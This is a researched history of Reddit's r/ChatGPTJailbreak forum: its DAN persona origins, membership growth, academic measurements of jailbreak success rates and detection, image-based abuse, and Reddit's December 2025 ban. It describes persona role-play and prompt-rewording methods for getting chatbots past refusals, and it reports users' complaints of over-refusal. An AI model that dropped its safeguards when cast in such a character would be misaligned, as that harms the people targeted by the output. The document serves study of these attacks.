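# r/ChatGPTJailbreak: how Reddit's chatbot jailbreaking forum began, grew and was banned

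## How chatbot jailbreaking began on Reddit and gained its own forum

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a forum on Reddit where people shared prompts meant to make ChatGPT, and later other chatbots, answer requests that their makers had set them to refuse. It opened within about three months of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. It had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025).

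### Jailbreaks, refusals and subreddits

ChatGPT's users borrowed the term "jailbreak" from iPhone owners, who jailbroke their phones to run apps that Apple had not approved. A chatbot jailbreak is a piece of text, or several in a row, typed into the same box as any other question. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking as a user practice, describes the typical jailbreak prompt as an inappropriate request "dressed up" in something broader, such as an elaborate scene.

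ChatGPT refused some requests because OpenAI, the company behind it, had trained it to. A language model produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next, using patterns in a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. Nothing in that process rules out slurs or instructions for a crime. OpenAI therefore added a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also use separate filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Vice reported that OpenAI's content policy at the time prohibited hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception. The company also had commercial reasons for caution. Microsoft and Meta had withdrawn their chatbots Tay and Galactica, which had both made headlines for offensive or otherwise troublesome answers.

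Reddit consists of thousands of subreddits, topic forums whose names begin with r/. Any reasonably established user can create one and automatically becomes its moderator, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. Members post, comment and vote, and posts with more votes appear higher on the page. Posters can also add a flair, a label such as "Jailbreak" that shows the type of post. Moderators are volunteers. Reddit's own staff, called administrators, rank above them and enforce sitewide rules on every subreddit. In the first half of 2024, moderators removed 1.6% of everything people shared on the site and administrators removed 1.5%, according to Reddit.

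### From launch day to DAN

The earliest workarounds spread on Twitter. By the end of ChatGPT's first day, users had found several, most of which used a fictional scenario or a pretext, and a blog post called *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. Its author already saw signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards, but argued that this was futile because, if a system has a capability, somebody will find a way to use it. That was a broad conclusion to draw from one day. The next ten weeks showed only that individual prompts stopped working and people kept writing new ones.

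Much of that writing happened on r/ChatGPT, the main subreddit for users of the chatbot. In December 2022 its members were trading ways to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal, or talk about Israel and the Palestinians as a catty teenager would. Some were building "evil" versions. A 22-year-old electrical engineering student read these threads. He posted as u/walkerspider and gave reporters only the name Walker. He spent about an hour and a half testing his own idea, which was to ask ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who was free of the usual restrictions. His post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of the forum, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023).

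The exact date of that post is uncertain, and there is slight doubt about who wrote the prompt. A screenshot published by Kotaku shows DAN giving the date as 14 December 2022, but this is poor evidence because ChatGPT had no access to the date and was making one up. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an encyclopedia of internet culture, credits the first instructional guide to another user, u/Seabout, on 15 December. The prompt in that guide matches, almost word for word, the opening that The Washington Post attributes to Walker. The two accounts probably describe the same prompt, which Walker wrote and Seabout passed on. A third user, u/AfSchool, posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December, so the original must have appeared within about two weeks of ChatGPT's release.

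Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that chatbot models only work out the most probable next word. On that account, a refusal is one likely continuation among others, and role-play works because a prompt that sets up a different character makes a different continuation likely. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attributed the weakness to adding safety measures after a model has learned from toxic text. He told Vice that such measures are "inherently limited" and that cleaning the text beforehand costs far more.

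Within days some users found that Walker's prompt no longer worked, and others posted reworded versions with new version numbers. David Blunk created DAN 3.0, which Know Your Meme dates to 9 January 2023. On 4 February u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which turned the role-play into a game that the character could lose. By 7 February there was also a DAN 6.0 and a pared-down variant called SAM, for "Simple DAN".

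Many on r/ChatGPT assumed that OpenAI was reading their posts and patching each jailbreak as it became popular. *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, in the newsletter Garbage Day, called them "increasingly paranoid" about it. They may have been right, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI declined to discuss DAN with Vice or The Washington Post. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model every week, so a prompt might have failed because of a targeted fix, a routine update or chance.

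Chance mattered because DAN never worked reliably. Reporters who tried it in February got mixed results. For *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023), CNBC staff asked for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model. ChatGPT declined, but DAN answered. DAN also wrote them a violent haiku, then refused to make it more violent. Vice's reporters got the chatbot to adopt the persona, but it turned down their requests in character. A commenter on Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023), a summary of Kotaku's article, pasted in the December wording and reported getting only a polite refusal.

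None of this slowed the publicity. Walker's post had been popular on r/ChatGPT but little known outside it. DAN 5.0 became much more widely known. A tweet about it on 5 February drew almost 7,300 likes in a day, and CNBC's article appeared on 6 February. Slashdot covered it on the 9th, Insider on the 12th and The Washington Post on the 14th. By CNBC's count, r/ChatGPT had nearly 200,000 subscribers. Many of them had no interest in jailbreaks.

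### What the participants wanted

Jailbreakers talked about play in almost every interview. u/SessionGloomy told Insider that DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task" and admitted wondering how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers (Getahun, 2023, *Breaking ChatGPT*). Shashank Pandey, a 16-year-old in India who wrote his own jailbreaks, told the magazine Inverse much the same. Alex Albert, who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors voted on prompts, many of them from Reddit, compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Fortune (2023), which interviewed Albert that April, reported that participants included tech workers and university professors as well as anonymous Reddit users.

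The second motive was annoyance. Walker thought the restrictions were also catching "content that probably shouldn't have been restricted". In an example from Garbage Day, ChatGPT responded to a request for a dirty joke by citing OpenAI's policies and ethical guidelines, while DAN told a mild pun about a tomato. Blunk approved of OpenAI taking responsibility for its model but thought it had become "too restrictive", and the other DAN authors whom Getahun interviewed agreed that some filters should exist. u/SessionGloomy told Inverse that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship".

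Some users' complaints were political. DAN 6.0's creator told Vice that ChatGPT had built-in "sociopolitical biases" that DAN helped to expose. Vice's reporters replied that what he called bias came largely from moderation tools meant to limit hateful speech and conspiracy theories, and that the underlying model had its own biases from the internet text it was trained on. Both views can be true, since a filter can suppress racist output and still refuse harmless requests or treat politicians unevenly. But DAN's answers are not evidence of what the model would say without its filters, because the prompt tells it to play a rebel.

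Curiosity about security was a common motive. Walker wanted to show that the restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict". Blunk compared the appeal of jailbreaking to that of cybersecurity, where breaking things is part of the work. DAN 6.0's creator said he hoped to help programmers by exposing ChatGPT's failures. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

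The handful of people who gave these accounts to reporters had nearly all written well-known prompts. Someone who wanted a phishing email had little reason to volunteer, and the security firm Check Point had already found would-be criminals getting round ChatGPT's moderation to produce scams and malware. Walker told Getahun that he had meant his character, DAN, to be neutral, but users soon had it explaining how to pull out a person's teeth for maximum pain.

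Later survey evidence suggests that the interviews overstated fun as a motive. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of respondents said they had deliberately jailbroken a chatbot. These users cited entertainment, exploring boundaries and obtaining specific information about equally often. The survey covered chatbot users in general, long after DAN, so the figures cannot be applied to r/ChatGPT in early 2023. They do show that jailbreaking became common and that many people do it to get specific information.

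OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the annoyed users when he explained jailbreaking. Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* quotes his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Altman recalled jailbreaking an iPhone as a boy and found it "very strange to be on the other side". He said that OpenAI wanted to give users a lot of control over the model "within some very broad bounds" but had not yet worked out how, and that the need for jailbreaking would shrink as it did. This explanation fits the complaints about over-refusal, but it doesn't fit well with Albert's comparison to a video game, since a player who enjoys getting past a barrier will look for whatever barrier remains. More control within the broad bounds also wouldn't help a user whose request lies outside them.

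### When the forum opened

Somebody created a separate subreddit for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, during these months. The best evidence for when is a brief remark in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreak prompts first posted on 7 August 2023. Most of the researchers were at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. *Do Anything Now* says the subreddit had attracted 12.8k members "in just six months". Six months before the posting date is 7 February 2023. The researchers must have looked up the membership before posting the paper, so the subreddit should have started a little earlier than that, unless they rounded a shorter period up to six months. It can hardly be older than ChatGPT itself, which was released on 30 November 2022.

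The same study offers a second clue to when the forum opened. The earliest prompts that Shen and colleagues extracted from r/ChatGPTJailbreak date from February 2023, which shows only that the forum was running by the end of that month. It may have opened earlier. The study's earliest prompts from r/ChatGPT also date from February 2023, although DAN had been on r/ChatGPT since December. The researchers found prompts there by looking for particular flairs and a standard layout, so they probably missed posts from before those conventions took hold.

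CNBC, Getahun and Garbage Day all placed the jailbreakers on r/ChatGPT. None of them mentioned a second forum, and neither did The Washington Post on 14 February. The forum may have been only a few days old, but reporters could also have missed one that had been nearly empty since Christmas.

The subreddit was therefore created between 30 November 2022 and early February 2023. January or early February seems more likely, if Shen and colleagues checked the membership shortly before they posted their paper. They collected posts from each subreddit's creation date onwards, so they presumably knew the exact day, but they did not publish it. Neither their paper nor the press reports from that February name the founder or any early moderators.

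The gap matters because the sudden fame of DAN 5.0 may well have prompted the forum if it opened in the first week of February. If it opened in December or January, some users of r/ChatGPT already wanted a place of their own when few people outside Reddit had heard of jailbreaking.

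## How jailbreak posts moved out of r/ChatGPT and how fast the new forum grew

In 2023 r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about one post for every hundred on r/ChatGPT, but in the second half of the year researchers found more new jailbreak prompts there than on r/ChatGPT, which looks like a migration. Most of the evidence comes from two versions of a study by Shen and colleagues. The August 2023 version covers Reddit posts up to 30 April 2023, and the 2024 version extends the count to 30 November 2023. Comparing them shows roughly what changed in between, though the way the researchers collected posts limits what the comparison can prove.

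### How the researchers found the prompts

Shen and colleagues ranked subreddits by the number of posts containing the word "ChatGPT". They then checked the top 20 by hand for forums whose flairs separated prompts from general chat. Three qualified: r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTJailbreak and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a forum for sharing prompts of every kind. For the first version, they downloaded 80,746 posts from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, going back to the day each forum opened.

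The researchers counted every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a possible jailbreak because of the forum's name, but on the two general forums they counted only posts with the flairs "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". A program then searched these posts for the standard layout in which users shared prompts, such as a table, and extracted the text. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each result. As a further check, three people sorted 200 supposed jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, randomly chosen from all the platforms in the study. Their agreement was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

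That check showed that people can tell a jailbreak prompt from an ordinary one, but not how many prompts the search had missed. On r/ChatGPT, the search probably missed many, because it left out prompts posted without the right flair or as screenshots. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a language model to label posts by topic, whatever their flair. By their count, 3.8% of r/ChatGPT posts in March 2023 concerned jailbreak prompts or techniques. The 108 prompts that Shen and colleagues extracted from the same forum amount to 0.14% of its posts up to the end of April. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.8% figure includes posts that only discuss jailbreaks and leaves very short or little-noticed posts out of the total. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the earlier study missed most jailbreak talk on r/ChatGPT.

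### Whether the posters moved

The two versions give these running totals:

| Subreddit | Posts to 30 April 2023 | Jailbreak prompts found | Posts to 30 November 2023 | Jailbreak prompts found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/ChatGPT | 79,436 | 108 | 163,549 | 176 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 456 | 73 | 1,602 | 225 |

The two forums together added 220 prompts, of which 152 (69%) came from r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Its share in the first version was 40%.

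But activity on r/ChatGPTJailbreak stayed roughly steady. If the forum opened around the start of February, it produced about 24 prompts a month until the end of April and about 22 a month afterwards. Its posting rate also stayed close to five a day. On r/ChatGPT, where the earliest prompts in the data also date from February, output fell from about 36 prompts a month to about 10 between the same two periods. If the people who stopped posting there had simply moved to r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it should have become busier. Newcomers who would once have posted on r/ChatGPT could still have gone straight to the specialised forum, replacing early members who had lost interest.

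Jailbreak prompts on r/ChatGPT declined partly because the whole forum slowed down. Sherwood News' *Subpar*, an undated article that appears to describe 2023, reported that comments had dropped to about half their April level and that membership was growing more slowly. Posts also fell, from an average of roughly 530 a day up to the end of April to 390 a day over the next seven months. Jailbreak prompts fell faster than posts overall, from 1.4 to 0.8 per thousand posts.

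The collection method may explain part of the remaining difference. If r/ChatGPT users stopped adding the flair, their prompts stayed on the forum but were no longer counted, whereas the count for r/ChatGPTJailbreak included prompts with or without flair. The researchers also changed their source of archived posts between the versions, so subtracting one total from the other assumes that both archives covered both forums about equally well.

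Dai and colleagues' labels, which don't depend on flair, show the same decline over a much longer period. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of r/ChatGPT posts in March 2023 to 0.4% in November 2025. Complaints about censorship and content policy hardly changed, at 5.9% in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025. This is what one would expect if discussion of how to get around the restrictions had moved elsewhere.

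A passing fad would also have this effect. Dai and colleagues argue that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feeling, and that ChatGPT gradually became an ordinary product. Jailbreaking on r/ChatGPT had depended unusually heavily on one novelty, DAN. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted jailbreak-related terms in 56,409 posts from the forum as of March 2023 and found that most of the talk was about DAN.

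Moderators removing jailbreak posts could have produced the same curve. Dai and colleagues left out removed posts, so a crackdown on jailbreaks would look the same in their data as a loss of interest. They do link a fall in posts showing off users' own projects partly to a change in r/ChatGPT's policy in mid-2024. Totals for each forum aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. That would require following individual accounts to see whether people who posted jailbreaks on r/ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 were on r/ChatGPTJailbreak by the autumn.

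### Who posted, and where the prompts went

The 225 prompts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak came from 183 accounts, so at least 141 of those accounts contributed exactly one. Across all the platforms that Shen and colleagues studied, 78.7% of contributors shared a jailbreak prompt only once. The researchers thought most contributors were amateurs, and noticed that the comments under a prompt were often about whether it worked.

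This suggests the forum was less a group of specialists than a place where people posted one idea and left. Jailbreakers weren't unusual in this, since the median r/ChatGPT poster in Dai and colleagues' data posted once in three years.

Shen and colleagues found a small core of 28 accounts that had been sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The most prolific user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days on three servers on Discord, a chat service divided into "servers" that people join through invitation links. Discord was at least as important as Reddit at this stage. In the first version of the study, six Discord servers yielded 295 jailbreak prompts, compared with 205 from the three subreddits.

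To track how prompts spread from place to place, the researchers compared the wording of all 1,405 jailbreak prompts in the second version. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, linked sufficiently similar texts and sorted them into 131 families. About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average and reached two forums, servers or sites. The larger ones lasted 208 days and reached seven, and 24 accounts shared them. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copied and adapted the prompts that worked and dropped the others. That is plausible, but publicity must have helped too, as it did for DAN.

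Most families of jailbreak prompts appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. However, the data can miss a family's first appearance. The earliest DAN prompt in the data comes from r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, weeks after DAN had become popular on r/ChatGPT. Some users also deliberately slowed the spread of their prompts. A family that the researchers named "Anarchy" took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and they found Discord users asking one another not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. People who wanted to keep a jailbreak secret could share it on Discord rather than on an open forum like r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

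Websites also competed with the forum. In early 2023, Alex Albert started Jailbreak Chat, a site for voting on prompts. His newsletter, The Prompt Report, had several thousand followers by April, according to Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone could submit a prompt to the site, which went up after a brief vetting, and that logged-in visitors could change their votes later. A prompt that had stopped working could therefore sink down the page. For someone who only wanted a working prompt, the site was more convenient than searching a forum.

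Jailbreak Chat held 78 prompts on 30 April 2023, slightly more than Shen and colleagues had extracted from r/ChatGPTJailbreak by then. It may not have grown much afterwards. Piet and colleagues searched 188 archived copies of the site, running to late December, and found 76 distinct prompts, excluding those that needed several messages or had no marked place for the user's question. Nobody maintained the site after 2024.

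A larger rival was FlowGPT, where users published and tagged prompts of all kinds. In the spring of 2023, it had 66 prompts tagged as jailbreaks. From September, more of the new prompt families appeared on websites, and two of the larger families appeared only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to package prompts with models as ready-made services, and that forums were increasingly used to promote these services. The first version of their paper had reported a shift from public platforms to private ones such as Discord, but the main finding changed after they added seven more months of data.

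The second finding, the apparent move to websites, also needs some caution. When Piet and colleagues re-examined Shen and colleagues' data, they threw out 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as role-play scenarios with a single purpose. Many were long stories designed to get explicit content out of models with weak safeguards. Piet and colleagues wanted only prompts that could be combined with any forbidden question, a narrower definition of a jailbreak than this history uses. Still, part of the apparent move was a new kind of material appearing on the websites, which need not have drawn anyone away from Reddit.

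### From 13,000 members to 229,000

The first version of the study by Shen and colleagues gives two member counts for r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 12.8k and 13.5k, presumably because the researchers checked twice, some time apart. Neither count is dated, but both must be from before the paper appeared in August 2023. The same version lists 2.3 million members for r/ChatGPT, about 170 times as many. The jailbreaking forum still ranked among the top 5% of subreddits, which mostly shows how small the typical subreddit is. The 2024 version of the study repeats the 2023 counts, so it doesn't show how large the forum was in 2024.

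The next dated figure is 229,000, which PiunikaWeb reported on 18 December 2025, the day of the ban. No dated count from 2024 or earlier in 2025 has turned up.

The forum grew 17-fold, from 13,500 to 229,000, in the 28 months from August 2023 to the ban, doubling about every seven months. If the count of 13,500 dates from as early as May 2023, the doubling time is nearly eight months.

This is only an average, and the two counts don't show how membership changed between them. Steady doubling would put membership at roughly 45,000 in August 2024, while a constant gain of about 7,600 people a month would put it at roughly 105,000. Both patterns fit the two counts, as would a few sudden surges with little growth between them.

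The member counts show that people joined faster after the summer of 2023 than before it. If the forum took about six months to reach 13,500 members, it gained a little over 2,000 a month at first, less than a third of its later monthly average.

Dai and colleagues found that posts on r/ChatGPT did not increase with its number of subscribers, and the same may have been true of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Shen and colleagues' post counts for r/ChatGPTJailbreak end in November 2023, when it was still getting about five posts a day.

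## How the forum's targets changed as new models appeared

When a company released a model, users shared prompts that got around its safeguards. Many of these prompts stopped working after the company retrained or replaced the model, so users reworded them, wrote new ones or tried a different chatbot. This cycle kept giving r/ChatGPTJailbreak's users something new to post. But most of the evidence for the cycle comes from outside the forum, or from tests that pooled the forum's prompts with those of other sites.

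### GPT-4 and the prompts that stopped working

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Alex Albert of Jailbreak Chat told VentureBeat soon afterwards that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models worked on GPT-4. He needed about a day to come up with one that did. In his experience OpenAI did not usually patch jailbreaks quickly, and most stopped working when the company trained a model further or replaced it. If he was right, general updates probably disabled many of the prompts that r/ChatGPT users thought OpenAI had targeted.

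Prompts also got longer. Shen and colleagues found that average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI introduced versions of ChatGPT with stronger security features. The family containing the original DAN prompt averaged 426 tokens (words or parts of words) and stopped spreading in October. Another family, which combined several tricks, averaged 934. Among the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested for the effect of length, longer ones worked slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

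GPT-3.5 remained the main target for a time after GPT-4 appeared. The prompt-sharing site FlowGPT required users to say which model a prompt was for, and 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% for GPT-4. One likely reason is that GPT-3.5 was free, while GPT-4 at first required a subscription. Shen and colleagues published no such breakdown for r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

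To measure how well the jailbreak prompts worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited, including malware, hate speech and legal advice. They combined these 390 questions with 55 jailbreak prompts, five from each of the 11 largest prompt families, and asked every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. The attack success rate is the share of forbidden questions that a model answers when a jailbreak prompt is used. A vague description of the subject did not count as an answer.

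| Model | Maker | Open weights | Success rate without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | No | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | No | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | No | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu AI | Yes | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly | Databricks | Yes | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
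| Vicuna | LMSYS | Yes | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

Five prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

The averages can be misleading because many of the "forbidden" questions were fairly tame. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak. Adding one lowered the figure to 90%, partly because a chatbot playing a character sometimes declined to discuss anything outside its role. But for questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5% to 52% on average, and to 100% with the best prompt.

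GPT-4 appears no more resistant than GPT-3.5 in this table, which is hard to reconcile with Albert's experience. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Albert was trying prompts written before GPT-4 existed, while Shen and colleagues collected theirs until December 2023, after users had had months to adapt them. The researchers also tested only the largest families of prompts, which had presumably grown large because they worked.

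In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues tested a broader selection of 448 prompts from several sites, including r/ChatGPTJailbreak. They found GPT-4 clearly more resistant than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Average success rates for different prompt types ranged from 20% to 29%, even though the researchers counted any reply short of a refusal as a success. Their questions were harsher, and none asked for legal or financial advice, which would lower the rates. Even so, a jailbreak copied at random from a forum in 2023 would probably have failed most of the time.

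OpenAI then made the old prompts much less effective. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March version and 0.671 on the June version, but only 0.103 on the version of 6 November 2023, where 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%) fell below 0.1. The November version answered about as many forbidden questions without a jailbreak as before, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused to add one and one when the sum was attached to an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

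That safeguard was easy to get around. When the researchers reworded the old prompts, the best success rate rose from 0.477 to as much as 0.857, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to improve on a prompt's original score. It therefore made sense for users to post a new version of a prompt when the old one failed.

There is little sign that Reddit had the best prompts. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, and three still scored above 0.8 on the November version, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT. On the March version, 16 of the 129 had scored above 0.95. Only two of those 16 came from Reddit, which had supplied 30% of all the jailbreak prompts in the study. These numbers are small, and the Reddit figures combine all three subreddits.

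### How fast the prompts changed

If users mostly revised old prompts, new jailbreaks should have resembled earlier ones. *JailbreaksOverTime*, a study by Piet and colleagues, tested something close to this by training a program to recognise jailbreaks and tracking how quickly it went out of date.

Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, part of which was from Reddit. The other 3,000 simulate what users of Jailbreak Chat might have tried, with ten prompts drawn for each day. Half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest.

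Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on its own predictions about which new messages were jailbreaks, with no further help from people. With the detector set to mistakenly flag one ordinary query in a thousand, this cut the share missed from about 4% to 0.3%. This kind of retraining only works if each week's jailbreaks closely resemble the previous week's, so the researchers concluded that jailbreaks changed slowly.

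The study's design made that conclusion somewhat more likely. The researchers drew the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks repeatedly from just 76 prompts and left out jailbreaks that took several messages or were computer-generated, so a wholly new technique had little chance of appearing in the data. But for prompts that people copied and pasted from forums, gradual revision fits what Shen and colleagues saw in the prompt families.

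The slow change in the prompts is consistent with the sudden drop in November. Retraining a large model is expensive, and Piet and colleagues note that its built-in safeguards are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Users could keep their prompts working with small revisions during those months, until a new version broke many of them at once.

### Other companies' chatbots

By April 2023 people were already trying jailbreaks on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard. Fortune reported that anonymous Reddit users were among them, but didn't name the subreddits. The most prolific contributor in Shen and colleagues' data, a Discord user, quickly moved prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard. This was easy to try and often worked. The best prompt written for ChatGPT also succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2.

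Prompts may since have become less likely to work across models. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. They found that attacks that succeeded on one model worked on others only to a limited extent. A forum covering several chatbots then would have needed different prompts for each.

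Much less is documented about r/ChatGPTJailbreak's own targets. In their 2023 paper, Shen and colleagues described it as a place for jailbreaking ChatGPT. The next description is from 18 July 2024, when Sarig wrote in *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow* that members discussed "various language models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Copilot". Gemini and Copilot were largely new names for Bard and the Bing chatbot, so only Anthropic's Claude was missing from Fortune's list of the year before.

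Sarig's article is a short promotional post for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against jailbreaks. It includes no post counts or dates for when members took up each model. No other account of the forum's targets in 2024 has turned up, so it's unknown whether members targeted Claude and Gemini regularly or occasionally that year, or which they moved on to first.

The forum kept the name r/ChatGPTJailbreak until it was banned. After the ban, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) described it more broadly, without naming it, as a community "dedicated to evading AI safety measures". A separate site registered two days after the ban also used the ChatGPTJailbreak name, although a scan by urlert lists Claude and Gemini among the site's subjects.

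The subreddit may have kept its name partly because ChatGPT was still the chatbot people talked about most. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) counted product names on cybercrime forums and found more threads about ChatGPT than about any other chatbot. Threads about Gemini increased in the second half of 2025, and those about Claude jumped in early 2026. Discussion of these newer chatbots seems to have added to discussion of ChatGPT rather than replaced it, though the cybercrime forums had different users from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, many of whom may have had no interest in jailbreaks.

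Newer models can still be jailbroken. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a test published in March, an automated attacker held five conversations with each of three models. It jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one each. Three of the four successes came in the first round. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models, and the attacker refused to produce an attack on three of its turns against Gemini.

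### Models that anyone can alter

OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone because the model ran on computers it controlled. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and alter it. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it, so they don't have to revise their prompts after each patch.

Users hardly needed a jailbreak for some open-weight models. Dolly, which Databricks released in April 2023, answered 85.7% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions when asked directly, and jailbreak prompts raised that only to 87.0%. Databricks had not trained it with human feedback to refuse such requests. Other open-weight models answered fewer of the questions (47.7% for Vicuna and 59.7% for ChatGLM), so open weights alone don't explain Dolly's result. Vicuna also lacked that training, but it had learned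 from the output of a model that had received it.

If an open-weight model refuses requests, its user can train it to stop. *Illusory Safety* (2025) showed this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose answers remained as good as before.

Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models were usually less capable than commercial ones, and that the larger open models needed 100 to 200 gigabytes of memory on several graphics processors. Few hobbyists had that hardware at home, but they could paste a prompt into ChatGPT for free, which helps explain why people kept jailbreaking it.

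Open-weight models were probably a side topic on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, though nobody seems to have counted the posts. Sarig named only company-run chatbots in describing the subreddit. People who ran models on their own computers had another forum, r/LocalLLaMA, which was one of the subreddits that Gasmi and colleagues monitored for attacks. There was still some demand for jailbreaks of open-weight models, since FlowGPT's users wrote them for models based on LLaMA, Meta's open-weight family.

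### From text to images

Image generators gave jailbreakers a new kind of output to pursue, one more likely than text to hurt other people. A faked nude picture of a real woman, for example, can harm her as soon as somebody shares it. The evidence that r/ChatGPTJailbreak members pursued such output is a thread about altering photographs with Gemini, which WIRED reported on in December 2025. One thread can't show how much of the forum's activity involved images, or when members began posting about them.

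The wider trend is better documented. In late December 2025, after Reddit had closed the forum, users of the social network X flooded its chatbot Grok with requests to undress or sexualise people in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They describe people simply asking for the pictures. As with Dolly, the safeguards were so weak that users had little need for a jailbreak.

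Some image jailbreaks work on more than one company's product. The security firm Mindgard found that a prompt used to make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). When Axios' reporters tried the prompt in July 2026, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

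## Reddit's ban of the forum in December 2025 and what followed

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025, citing Rule 8, its sitewide rule against breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. Five days later, WIRED reported that a thread on the forum had helped people make fake pictures of real women in bikinis. Those pictures broke a different rule, and it is unknown whether they led to the ban.

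### The ban and the WIRED report

PiunikaWeb covered the ban the same day, relying mainly on users' posts. u/Mean_Wrongdoer1979 was among the first to point out that the forum had disappeared, and another user wrote on X that Reddit had given the community no warning. Ordinary members couldn't be sure of that, because Reddit might have written privately to the moderators. No moderator is known to have given a public account.

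Reddit had not promised to warn communities before banning them. In a report to the state of California covering the first half of 2024, it wrote that communities that repeatedly broke its sitewide rules "may also be subject to warnings or bans". Reddit could also restrict a subreddit without closing it.

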